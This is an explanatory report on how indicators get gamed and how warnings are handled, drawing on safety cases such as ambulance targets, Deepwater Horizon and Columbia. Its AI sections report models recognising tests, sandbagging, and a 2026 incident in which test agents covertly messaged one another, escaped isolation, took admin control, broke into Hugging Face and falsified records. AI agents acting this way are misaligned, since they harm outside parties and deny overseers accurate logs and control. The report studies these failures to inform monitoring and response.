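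The same limit applies to medical surrogates. Suppose 30 drugs have lowered a blood value and none had a hidden harm. By the rule of three, up to about 10% of similar drugs could still have one. If a company then screens a million compounds for the largest effect on that blood value, the compounds it selects may not be similar to those 30 drugs. Some may have such a large effect because they disrupt many processes in the body, so more than 10% of the selected compounds could be harmful.

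### When an indicator survives

Let I be the true value of what an indicator measures, such as the actual number of leaks, and let M be the recorded value. The difference between them is the error, e, so M = I + e. Harm depends on I through some function h, and on everything else through u:

harm = h(I) + u = h(M − e) + u

An optimiser lowers M, and harm falls too if the reduction comes from I rather than e, if a lower I still means less harm, and if u doesn't rise. The error can account for the reduction in two ways: by chance, when someone selects the lowest of many readings, or because someone's actions affect the measurement. An indicator should therefore survive if:

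1. the available actions affect harm only through what the indicator measures;
2. selection is mild relative to the error;
3. the optimiser can't touch the measurement;
4. conditions stay within the tested range.

Depot managers could break the first condition by pumping fuel at half speed, which puts less pressure on the seals. Leaks would fall, and the managers would record them accurately, but tankers would stay twice as long with hot engines close to the fuel, so fires might become more common. This condition extends Prentice's fourth criterion from the treatments in a trial to every action the managers could take, including those nobody has tried. It is stricter than necessary, because a proxy can remain useful despite some unmeasured harm if the measured benefit is larger. Blood pressure drugs, for example, have side effects but still prevent strokes.

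The scoring bug shows why the second condition matters. The 10,000 versions had no side effects and nobody tampered with the test, but selection still picked out the errors. How mild selection must be depends on the kind of error. If errors are independent and normally distributed, the developer can select as hard as it likes and discount the result. If errors are rare but gross, it needs to know how rare they are. If it has checked m options and found no gross errors, the rule of three puts their rate at up to 3/m. The chance that n new options include at least one is then up to about 3n/m. To keep this below 10%, m must be at least 30 times n, so choosing safely among 100 new options would require having checked 3,000 others. Checking the winner by a different method usually takes much less work.

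An optimiser can break the third condition even if nobody intends to cheat. A drug that reacts with the chemicals in a cholesterol test could make cholesterol appear to fall. If a company screened thousands of compounds using only that test, it might select this drug over ones that work. It is especially hard to stop language models from affecting the measurement directly, because a reward model has to read the answers it rates. Training can therefore favour any wording that raises the rating without improving the answer.

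In Gui and colleagues' experiments, a small change in conditions broke an indicator. They used the same reward model, Tulu-3 8B, to rate the same 256 answers to each of 500 maths problems with and without the question. When the model received the question and the answer together, accuracy was highest when choosing from 64 answers, and any decline after that was too small to be sure of. When it received only the answer, accuracy was highest when choosing from 4 answers and was 6 percentage points lower with 256. The missing question does not fully explain this drop, because hiding the question while keeping the usual format caused no clear decline.

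To meet the fourth condition, the tested range has to cover which people or depots the indicator changes in, as well as how much its average changes. The hypothetical blood sugar drug produced normal levels and still raised deaths, because it worked only in frail patients.

Nobody can check the first and fourth conditions for actions that nobody has thought of, so it is often more practical to limit the actions. The depot company could pay its bonus only when managers reduce leaks by approved methods whose other effects its engineers have studied. The company would then give up any better method that a manager might have invented.

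*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about AI. In one example, an agent maintains the software for an energy grid and is rewarded based on the number of outages and the results of simulated tests. An agent acting at random would probably do little damage, because it would struggle to get even one software change accepted. A far more capable agent could find extreme strategies that nobody considered when writing the reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, fully optimising a fixed reward based on outcomes leads to catastrophe, while limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces something valuable. Their proof assumes that optimising an arbitrary goal would usually turn out far worse than doing nothing useful, and that the reward never changes.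 It therefore doesn't cover a developer who keeps correcting the reward, but each correction would still have to come before the agent finds a strategy that can't be undone.

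## Detecting and limiting gaming

Gaming an indicator means improving its value without reducing the harm it stands for. Some gaming is fraud, but much of it is honest work on whatever head office measures. Managers have to notice gaming before they can correct the indicator, and the people who benefit from a good score have little reason to report it.

### Injuries missing from the records

The easiest way to lower a reported injury rate is to leave some injuries unreported. Boden and Ozonoff (2008), in *Capture–Recapture Estimates of Nonfatal Workplace Injuries and Illnesses*, estimated how many injuries were missing from official records in six US states. For 1998 to 2001, they compared a government survey of employers with the states' records of compensation claims. Both should have included any injury that kept someone off work for longer than a short waiting period.

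In Washington state, the survey represented 110,312 of these injuries and the compensation records contained 200,254, with 104,664 on both lists. The survey had therefore caught 52% of the injuries in the compensation records. If it caught the same share of all injuries, the total was

110,312 × 200,254 / 104,664 ≈ 211,000

and the survey missed about 101,000 of them. After adjusting for differences between workers, injuries and employers, Boden and Ozonoff estimated that the survey caught between 51% and 76% of injuries, depending on the state.

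The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't make an injury more likely to be on the other. That is optimistic, because an injury the worker tells nobody about will probably be on neither. If the two lists are strongly linked, the survey's share falls to between 37% and 71%.

These gaps don't prove gaming. Boden and Ozonoff say they don't know the main causes, which could include ignorance of the rules and late reports as well as fear of an inspection. The problem seems to have persisted. ForConstructionPros' *Experts Call for Better Use of OSHA Injury Data* describes a March 2025 paper by Michaels and Wagner that found gaps in American injury reporting.

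Rewards for low injury rates could widen the gaps in injury reporting. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, estimated that 22% of American manufacturers had such rewards. BP's Texas City refinery had them before the 2005 explosion. GAO found only two studies of whether these rewards affect reporting. Neither found a link, but experts still suspected one. According to Insurance Journal's *Do Safety Incentives Discourage Workers from Reporting Injuries?* (2012), they worried most about large rewards combined with injuries that are minor or easy to hide. They also worried about peer pressure. If everyone in a crew of 20 loses a $100 bonus when one of them reports a sprained wrist, the report costs the other 19 a total of $1,900.

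The experts' suspicion is plausible, but two studies are too few to settle the question. US regulators have acted on it anyway. According to SHRM's *Viewpoint*, an opinion piece for human resources managers, a rule that took effect at the end of 2016 prohibits employers from discouraging injury reports.

### Safety bonuses and Deepwater Horizon

In April 2010, a BP oil well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath Transocean's Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, and the explosion killed 11 people. Executives were visiting the rig at the time, partly to celebrate its low injury rate, according to the US Chemical Safety Board's report on the disaster (CSB, 2016).

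Transocean based 20% of its senior managers' bonuses on safety, 70% on financial results and 10% on building new rigs. The safety part had three measures: the recordable injury rate, a score for how badly each incident could have hurt someone, and the number of dropped objects that could have caused a serious injury or death. None of them separately measured how well the company was preventing blowouts.

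For 2010, the year of the disaster, Transocean's formula produced a safety payout of 115%. Part of the explanation is that a company with 10,000 workers logs about 20 million hours a year, so 11 deaths add only 0.11 to its recordable rate (11 × 200,000 / 20,000,000), and a modest fall in minor injuries would hide them. The board committee cut the payout to 67.4% by setting the injury-rate part to zero, but the company still called 2010 its "best year in safety performance". Fortune's *Transocean's safety bonus buffoonery* (2011) pointed out that the board had withheld bonuses the year before because of safety concerns. After a public outcry, the executives donated their safety bonuses, worth more than $250,000, to the families of the dead workers.

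The CSB doesn't show that anyone falsified these figures or that the bonuses caused the blowout. The formula used accurate figures but rewarded the wrong thing. Similarly, Tesoro's refinery in Anacortes, Washington, won a national safety award for its low injury rate a few weeks before an explosion there killed seven workers.

Transocean had a separate problem with an indicator based on workers' own reports. Every worker on the rig had to submit a card each day describing a safe or unsafe act. Some hesitated to write honest cards because they feared someone would be disciplined. Others wrote pointless ones to meet the quota, and people at safety meetings discussed the number of cards instead of their contents. Seven months before the blowout, Transocean's president told colleagues he was "not convinced at all" that the company had the right leading indicators.

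### Ambulances and the eight-minute target

The evidence about gaming is better for England because researchers could examine the distribution of individual records. Ambulance services there had to reach 75% of calls about possibly life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. From 2002 the government published a rating of zero to three stars for each service. The target counted heavily towards the rating, and the chief executive of a service with no stars could lose their job.

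Reported performance improved. Before the ratings, some services reached only about 40% of these calls in time, but from 2003 the average for England was above 75%. Wales, which had the same target but no public ratings, stayed below 60%.

*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that some of the improvement in ambulance response times came from altered records. In about a third of the services, staff had "corrected" response times to less than the eight-minute target. One chart of response times has a tall spike at eight minutes and a sharp drop just after it, where accurate records would show a gradual decline.

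The falsified times explain only part of the gain. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) reports an estimate that the worst "corrections" to the times improved a service's results by at most 6%, while real improvements were as large as 20%. London's service, for example, went from 40% to 75% after it improved its planning and management.

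Bevan and Hamblin were more troubled by the definitions. Each service decided for itself which calls were life-threatening, and the share of calls classed that way ranged from less than 10% to more than 50%. A service could therefore improve its score by putting slow calls in a less urgent category. Staff at many services alleged this happened, although inspectors found hard evidence of it only once. Services also started the clock at different moments. Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* adds that a motorbike's arrival could stop the clock even if the patient needed an ambulance. As a result, about one in four patients who needed to go to hospital had a hidden wait.

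Ambulance response times were falsified at a third of services, yet LSE, the university where Bevan worked, later listed them among the measures that are hard to manipulate. The response-time target still probably did more good than harm, because the real gains were larger than the false ones.

### Drugs approved on a surrogate

A US drug company that wins accelerated approval based on a surrogate endpoint still has to run a trial to confirm the benefit. Once sales begin, the company has less reason to finish that trial quickly, because a delay does it little harm and a failed trial could lead to the drug being taken off the market.

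Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) followed 46 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs, granted from 2013 to 2017, for more than five years each. Trials showed that patients lived longer or better in 20 cases (43%). The FDA converted 29 of the approvals to regular ones, at least nine of them without that evidence. The other 26 drugs may still have helped patients, since some trials were unfinished and others measured only a surrogate.

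In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to require that the confirmatory trial be under way before it approves the drug, and to withdraw an approval faster. Companies must also report progress every six months. Draft guidance from January 2025 explains what "under way" means, including that the trial should have begun enrolling patients. These rules reduce delay, but they don't prevent a company from confirming one surrogate with another.

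Regular approvals can rest on thin public evidence too. Craven (2024), in *Study*, reports on a review of 37 surrogates that the FDA lists for chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22 (59%), the reviewers found no published analysis that pooled trials to test whether effects on the surrogate predicted effects on patients. The FDA may have unpublished evidence for some, and the reviewers want the agency to publish a summary of the evidence for each surrogate.

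### Tests that AI models have seen or can recognise

AI test scores can be misleading even if nobody intends to cheat. One cause is contamination, which means that training text from the internet may include the answers to public tests. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI, a data company, wrote about 1,200 new school maths problems to match a popular public test. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, although the leading models showed little sign of a drop.

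New questions don't limit gaming if a model can tell it is being tested. In 2025, Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one from a test and one from real use, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the first as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time. People would have done so 92% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

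Models sometimes say, without being asked, that they suspect they are being tested. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, its published test results for the model, reported such remarks in about 13% of the conversations run by an automated tester. In 2026 Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, examined an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo found no striking misbehaviour, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo didn't think the results were much evidence either way.

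A model that recognises a test skews the result only if it behaves differently because of it. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the situations it takes to be real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, testers will measure a rate of 0.4%, a fifth of the rate users will experience.

A model might also deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. In a 2025 exercise at the UK government's AI Security Institute, one team trained five models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and a second team couldn't reliably identify which ones. Training on a single correct example restored the underperforming models' full ability, but it sometimes improved the ordinary models too, so an improvement wasn't proof of sandbagging. The training is still useful to a developer who only wants to know how dangerous a model could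 be, because it brings out the ability whether or not the model was sandbagging.

Testers have often relied on models' written reasoning to notice gaming, but this evidence is weakening as newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

### Four checks for gaming

**Bunching at a cut-off.** People who alter results usually alter the ones that narrowly missed. To check for this, inspectors of English ambulance services fitted a line to the number of calls answered at each moment between seven and eight minutes, extended it to predict the number for the next minute, and compared the prediction with the records. But altered times end up in the minute before the eight-minute cut-off, so fitting the line to minutes further away is safer.

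Suppose an ambulance service answers 6,800 urgent calls and records response times of eight minutes or less for 5,125 of them (75.4%). An analyst fits a line to four of the minutes below, leaving out the two on either side of the cut-off.

| Response time | Recorded calls | Calls predicted by the line |
|---|---|---|
| 5:01 to 6:00 | 624 | 620 |
| 6:01 to 7:00 | 556 | 560 |
| 7:01 to 8:00 | 650 | 500 |
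| 8:01 to 9:00 | 290 | 440 |
| 9:01 to 10:00 | 377 | 380 |
| 10:01 to 11:00 | 323 | 320 |

There are 150 more calls than expected just before the cut-off and 150 fewer just after it. Allowing for error in the line, chance would typically change the ninth-minute count by about 24. The shortfall is about six times that, too large to dismiss as ordinary variation. If those 150 calls really took more than eight minutes, the service answered 4,975 in time, or 73.2%, and missed its target.

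A spike in recorded response times just under the target can't prove fraud. Crews who drive faster when they are about to miss the target would produce the same spike without falsifying anything, so the analyst should compare the recorded times with the vehicles' location data. Rounding can also cause spikes. Bevan and Hamblin show a service with a spike at every whole minute because staff had recorded many times to the nearest minute. Checking for spikes also can't find slow calls that someone moved to another category.

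If reported minor events fall while serious ones do not, that may be a sign of gaming, because drips are easier to hide than vapour clouds. If the fuel-depot company's leaks really halved, and vapour clouds fell in proportion, it should expect 11 clouds a year instead of 22, and would have only about a 1% chance of seeing 20 or more. Twenty clouds would therefore be a good reason to inspect the depots. The managers might still be honest, because they may have fixed only the small leaks that never form clouds.

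A growing gap between rewarded and unrewarded indicators can be a sign of gaming. The English star ratings weighted some ambulance standards more heavily than others, and Bevan and Hamblin report how many services met each one.

| Standard | Weight in the ratings | Met in 2000–01 (of 32) | Met in 2003–04 (of 31) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of life-threatening calls within 8 minutes | High | 3 | 22 |
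| 95% of other calls within 14 minutes (19 in rural areas) | Low | 13 | 11 |
| 75% of other calls within 8 minutes | None | 1 | 1 |

The government partly wanted this gap, since life-threatening calls should come first. The gap is a warning sign when the neglected work also matters. Bevan and Hood describe a hospital that met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up visits, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

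Financial targets can have a similar effect on safety. *Managers may compromise safety due to earnings expectations, study says* (2017) reports that Caskey and colleagues found 10 to 15% more injuries at American companies that had just met or narrowly beaten investors' profit forecasts (ISHN, *Study*). The researchers suspect that managers cut spending on training and oversight and gave workers more to do. The finding is a correlation, but it gives safety inspectors an easy way to choose which companies to visit.

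A higher score on a public test than on new tasks suggests contamination, but the new tasks may be harder. If a model scores 90% on a public test and solves 14 of 20 new tasks, its true success rate on the new tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. Testers can check whether the new tasks are harder by giving both tests to older models whose training ended before either test existed. If those models also score 20 points lower on the new tasks, difficulty explains the gap.

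An independent survey can play the same role for human institutions. In 2004–05, English hospitals reported that 96% of emergency patients spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77% of surveyed patients said they had. Patients may misremember, but a 19-point gap warrants investigation.

### Protections and their costs

The checks work after the fact. Several protections can reduce gaming beforehand, and each has a cost.

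| Protection | Problem it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential reporting with limited immunity | People hide mistakes because they fear punishment | The near-miss count rises and no longer works as a score |
| Separating learning from reward | People hide events to protect a bonus | Managers lose an incentive that may have been working |
| Independent measurement | People record their own results | Money, delay and access to sensitive information |
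| Withheld and rotating tests | Developers or models prepare for known questions | Scores from different years are hard to compare |
| Random audits | People alter records | Staff time, and suspicion of honest mistakes |
| Several indicators | People neglect whatever nobody counts | More false alarms |

The best-known confidential reporting system is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976 for the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator. A pilot who accidentally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. This protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations, and it is not available to anyone the regulator has found in violation during the previous five years. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, removes names before sharing the reports.

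The system has received more than two million reports, so people evidently trust it. That count doesn't show how many crashes the system has prevented, and because reporting is voluntary, the reports can't show how common a problem is.

Better reporting also makes an organisation look more dangerous. Suppose the depot company has 200 near misses in a year and staff report 25% of them, so it records 50. The next year it introduces confidential reporting and repairs its worst equipment. Near misses fall to 160, but staff now report 60% of them, so the recorded number rises to 96. If the board had promised managers bonuses for a low count, they would lose those bonuses even though the depots had become safer.

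The company can estimate the reporting rate by comparing reports with an automatic record. If the tank gauges show 40 overfills and staff reported 24 of them, the reporting rate is 60%. This method works only for events that instruments can detect, and people may report those events more readily than others.

Separating learning from reward means that nobody's pay or job depends on near-miss reports, so staff have less reason to hide near misses. The ambulance figures are the main evidence against doing this for every indicator. Bevan and Hamblin conclude that a measure with no incentive to game it is unlikely to be taken seriously. Wales also had poor management and old vehicles, so its lack of public ratings may not explain the whole shortfall. A sensible compromise is to attach rewards to something outsiders can verify, such as completed repairs, and use near-miss reports only for learning.

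That compromise depends on independent measurement, which AI developers largely lack. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the published safety policies of 12 developers against practices from other dangerous industries, and seven scored zero for internal audit. The grades cover only published policies, so some developers may do more in practice. Outside testers would be more independent than internal auditors, but they need deep access to models that developers want to keep secret. A tester who depends on a developer for future work may also hesitate to publish a bad result.

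Withheld tests protect against contamination while the questions stay secret. Each use risks exposing the questions, so testers rotate them. Giving the old and new versions to the same models for one round shows how scores on the two compare. Secrecy also makes a test harder for outsiders to criticise. A model can still recognise that it is being tested, even on questions it has never seen, so developers also need to examine behaviour in real use, which somewhat reduces users' privacy.

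Bevan and Hood favour random checks, and compare them to speed cameras when drivers know where the cameras are but not which ones are switched on. If auditors check a random 10% of records, a manager who falsifies 5 records has a 41% chance of being caught, and one who falsifies 20 has an 88% chance. These figures assume auditors recognise every false record they see. Auditors also can't find an unreported leak by sampling reports, so some checks have to be unannounced visits.

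In 2002, auditors spot-checked waiting lists at 41 English health trusts and found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at 3. Most of the errors may have been honest, and treating them all as fraud would make staff less willing to cooperate. Detection is also not enough to stop gaming. Inspectors had identified Wiltshire's ambulance service as one of the worst offenders, yet its staff changed the recorded times of nearly 700 more calls in 2005 and 2006.

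Using several indicators helps most when they have different weaknesses. Bevan and Hamblin suggest recording how often ambulance crews restart a patient's heart, as well as how fast they arrive. If recorded times improved but crews restarted no more hearts than before, that would be a reason to check the times. Adding many similar indicators is less useful. The star ratings for English health trusts used about 50 kinds of target, and trusts still gamed the few that mattered most. More indicators also mean more false alarms. With ten independent indicators that each have a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given year, the chance of at least one is 40%.

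## Setting the alert level and responding to warnings

Suppose the fuel-depot company has made its leak counts hard to game. The head of safety still has to decide how many leaks should trigger an inspection. She should decide before the figures arrive, because a manager who is behind on deliveries can easily find a reason to dismiss a high count.

### When a weak warning justifies action

If she acts and no harm was coming, she pays the cost of a false alarm, F. If she waits and harm was coming, she pays the cost of a miss, M, which is how much worse off she is than if she had acted. Let p be the probability that harm is coming, given the warning. Acting then has an average cost of (1 − p)F and waiting has an average cost of pM, so she should act when

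pM > (1 − p)F, or p > F / (F + M)

If a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, she should act on a 1% chance of harm.

Most warnings of rare harms are false. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of an AI developer's test runs would lead to a serious security breach. The developer's monitor flags 90% of those runs and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heading for a breach | 90 | 10 | 100 |
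| Harmless | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| All runs | 5,085 | 94,915 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 flagged runs, or 1.8%, are dangerous, but stopping all of them can still be worthwhile. Suppose stopping a harmless run costs $20,000 and missing a breach costs $4 million. The developer should then stop any run with more than a 0.5% chance of a breach, and flagged runs exceed that threshold. For each breach prevented, stopping about 55 harmless runs costs $1.1 million, while preventing the breach saves $4 million. Even so, staff who have cleared 50 false alarms in a row may well want to switch the monitor off.

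If outsiders bear 90% of the cost of a breach and the developer counts only its own $400,000, its threshold rises to 4.8%, and it will ignore every flag. This is one reason to let someone outside the company influence the alert level.

A second check that takes little effort can also help. If another monitor with the same accuracy and independent errors flags the same run, the probability of a breach rises from 1.8% to about 24%.

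To set an alert level using the rule, the head of safety has to work out what each value of the indicator implies. An old depot normally has 5 leaks a quarter. Suppose that at any time one of the 50 old depots has a bad batch of seals, which doubles its leaks to 10 a quarter.

| Leaks in a quarter | Chance of a bad batch | Sound depots with at least this many | Depots with bad seals with at least this many |
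|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.7% | 24% | 87% |
| 8 | 3.4% | 13% | 78% |
| 9 | 6.6% | 7% | 67% |
| 10 | 12% | 3% | 54% |
| 11 | 22% | 1% | 42% |

If a needless inspection costs $10,000 and a missed bad batch costs $90,000, she should send inspectors once the probability of a bad batch reaches 10%, so the alert level is 10 leaks. If a missed batch costs $900,000, the alert level drops to 7. At that level, inspectors will visit about 12 depots with no bad batch every quarter, but they will catch 87% of bad batches instead of 54%.

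### Allowing for change between tests

An indicator can pass a dangerous value before anyone measures it again. Suppose a developer wants stronger safeguards in place before its models can complete 50% of a set of dangerous hacking tasks. It tests every three months, needs two months to install the safeguards, and has a test that can be wrong by 5 percentage points. Its models improve by up to 4 points a month. The alert level should be

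limit − fastest growth × (time between tests + time to respond) − test error

= 50 − 4 × (3 + 2) − 5 = 25%

If progress becomes twice as fast, the alert level falls to 5%, which many harmless models would reach. Testing every month instead of every three months would raise it back to 21%.

The growth rate is the hardest part to estimate, and Anthropic abandoned its fixed margin because nobody could forecast that rate reliably. Another option is to add an earlier stage of testing that takes fewer resources. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for developers whose models are not yet among the most capable, starts with such evaluations and sets "pre-hazard" thresholds before the hazardous ones. OpenAI created a margin differently. It tightened controls on Astra because it could not rule out that the model was over the threshold.

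### Why near misses reassure people

People often become less careful after a near miss, when they should usually become more careful. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argued in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* that organisations fail to learn from near misses because managers evaluate them as successes and feel safer. In one study, students, NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose mission had succeeded, failed or avoided failure only by luck. They rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one.

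In a second set of studies, Dillon and Tinsley tested how near misses affect decisions. In one experiment, two groups saw data on failures, and one of them also read a paragraph about near misses. People who learned of near misses judged the risk to be lower and chose the riskier option more often.

A near miss can justify some reassurance, because it is evidence that a barrier works. Suppose the head of safety thinks it equally likely that tanks at a new depot overfill once a year or once a decade, and equally likely that the automatic cut-out fails one time in 5 or one time in 50. In the first year, one tank overfills and the cut-out stops the pump before the tank overflows. Her estimate of the cut-out's failure rate should fall slightly, from 11% to 10%. But the overfill is strong evidence that overfills are common, so her estimate of overflows per year should rise by more than a third,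 from 0.06 to 0.08.

The way people describe a near miss can change how others respond. *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) quotes a study by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, which found that people underestimate later dangers when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, but become more careful when they see it as a disaster that almost happened. A report on a vapour cloud should therefore begin with "the cloud stopped 10 metres from a running engine" instead of "no fire and no injuries".

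NASA had many such warnings before it lost the space shuttle Columbia. During the launch in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. As the shuttle returned to Earth 16 days later, hot gas entered the damaged wing and Columbia broke apart, killing all seven astronauts.

Foam had come off the shuttles' fuel tanks on more than 80% of the 79 flights for which investigators had pictures, although the design rules did not allow it. Because the shuttles kept returning safely, managers came to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. Investigators identified six flights before Columbia's last that had lost foam from the same part of the tank. All six landed safely, but that record is consistent with a chance of disaster as high as 39% per flight. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers did not pursue the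 request.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Most of them ran on an unreleased research model, and some on GPT-5.6 Sol. They were working on ExploitGym, a test of how well models can attack flawed software, and OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents were not supposed to have contact with one another or open access to the internet.

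The table combines dates from OpenAI's technical report and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents in training began leaving one another messages in a shared software store, and some reached the internet. An internal team noticed both kinds of activity late in the month. | In early July, the leaders handling security incidents still did not know about the message board. |
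| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run that were using the store as a message board. | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. |
| 5 July | The store had crashed, and responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. | OpenAI took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and rebuilt it. |
| 7 July | | Cybersecurity tests resumed. |
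| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and started a new message board. | The tests continued. |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face. | The tests continued. |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity. | OpenAI began stopping the tests, and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. |

Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

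Responders confirmed that the alert on 27 June was real: agents were communicating when they should have been isolated. They then had to judge how likely this was to lead to something worse. Suppose that stopping the tests for a week would have cost $500,000 and a break-in at another company would have cost $20 million. Stopping was then the better choice if it would have prevented a break-in that had more than a 2.5% chance of happening. By 5 July, agents had taken control of an internal system, and it is hard to see how anyone could have been confident that the chance was lower than that.

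Important warnings are easier to recognise after the event, and a fair judgement of the decision on 27 June would also need to consider how many similar alerts had come to nothing. OpenAI said in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in the summary published the same day it said "should have".

The repairs on 5 and 6 July closed the routes that responders had found, but they did not remove a major cause. Agents that could not solve their tasks kept looking for other ways to get a good score, and they had the same reason to look when the tests resumed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some may be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

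Restarting work after a warning should require evidence about what caused the warning, as well as about the known routes to harm. At a fuel depot, for example, replacing a burst hose is not enough if nobody knows why the pressure was too high.

### What outside investigators could check

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents did. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 records of agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files. It found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack.

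Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many already had the correct answers but feared that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

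METR also found that agents had created false entries in about 7% of the records, all on a small scale. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. The two statements may refer to different logs, but METR's finding is a reason to store monitoring records where agents can't change them.

The investigation provides strong independent evidence of what the agents did, but not of how well OpenAI handled the warnings. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records were from 7 July or later. The events in May and OpenAI's own response were out of scope. METR took no payment, but OpenAI provided free use of its models for the analysis and could remove non-public information from the report. The researchers also had to rely heavily on AI agents to read the records, and these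 agents often made mistakes. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* is an outside account, but it relies on OpenAI's technical report for its description of the missed warnings.

### Pausing by default

OpenAI has since changed what happens after an alert. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, responders then have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

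On 27 June, the run continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, a serious alert stops a run unless staff can show that it is safe to continue. The speed of the attack supports the short deadline. Agents went from running commands on one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator-level access across several in under 13 hours, so a daily review could have missed all of it.

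The check also makes false alarms less disruptive. In the earlier example, if staff can clear 90% of the false alarms within half an hour, the developer pauses about 500 harmless runs instead of 4,995. Monitoring takes substantial computing power, roughly 20% of what the monitored activity uses.

OpenAI says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but the company improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident, so detecting the same behaviour again is an easy test. The system also relies partly on the models' written reasoning, which OpenAI has found less informative in Astra than in GPT-5.6 Sol.

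For each alert level, the depot company should write down who can stop work, how long they have to decide, and what evidence they need before restarting. It should also name someone to receive every warning, so that one team's report reaches the people who handle the next warning.

### What a score of zero can support

After the breach, OpenAI built a test to see whether other models would behave the same way. For some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks, it planted a second copy of the answer as a trap, or honeypot, in nearby systems that the model had no permission to attack.

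OpenAI first reported that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the forbidden systems in 56% of tests and that Astra never did. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives Sol's rate as 55.4% at the highest reasoning effort, while its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 48%. Whichever figure is right, the gap between the models is far too large to be due to chance.

The upper limit on Astra's true attack rate depends on the number of runs. OpenAI reports that Astra arguably tried to contact other agents in 0.2% of runs, which implies at least 400 runs, though perhaps not all at the same level of effort. By the rule of three, no attacks in 400 runs would mean that the true rate could be as high as 0.75%. In July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. At a rate of 0.75%, 20,000 agents would include about 150 attackers.

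Agents can also influence one another. Of 533 agents METR looked at that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack on Hugging Face began, more than 90% quickly joined in. A model that almost never attacks when working alone might do so much more often after seeing others succeed. OpenAI tested part of this with a simulated message board that encouraged improper actions. Sol followed the board's instructions 52% of the time, and Astra never did.

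The zero on OpenAI's test did not carry over even to other difficult hacking tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking tasks in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, and Astra went outside the intended limits in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs.

Astra often considered whether the institute's tests were simulations, which makes the results harder to interpret. If it attacks only when it correctly believes it is in a simulation, the 12% overstates the danger. One objection in the LessWrong forum post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* is that the same awareness could make a good result misleading. OpenAI accepts that its result of zero does not show that Astra would respect every limit in real use.

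Evidence from ordinary work is less dramatic but covers more situations. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with both models. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol, though Astra was more likely to be flagged for searching for credentials. Together, these results support the claim that Astra respects limits better than Sol, but they don't justify testing it with weaker isolation.

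### Reporting to governments

Other developers can learn from a warning only if someone tells them about it. SB 53, a 2025 California law on advanced AI, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, according to the State Assembly's analysis of the law.

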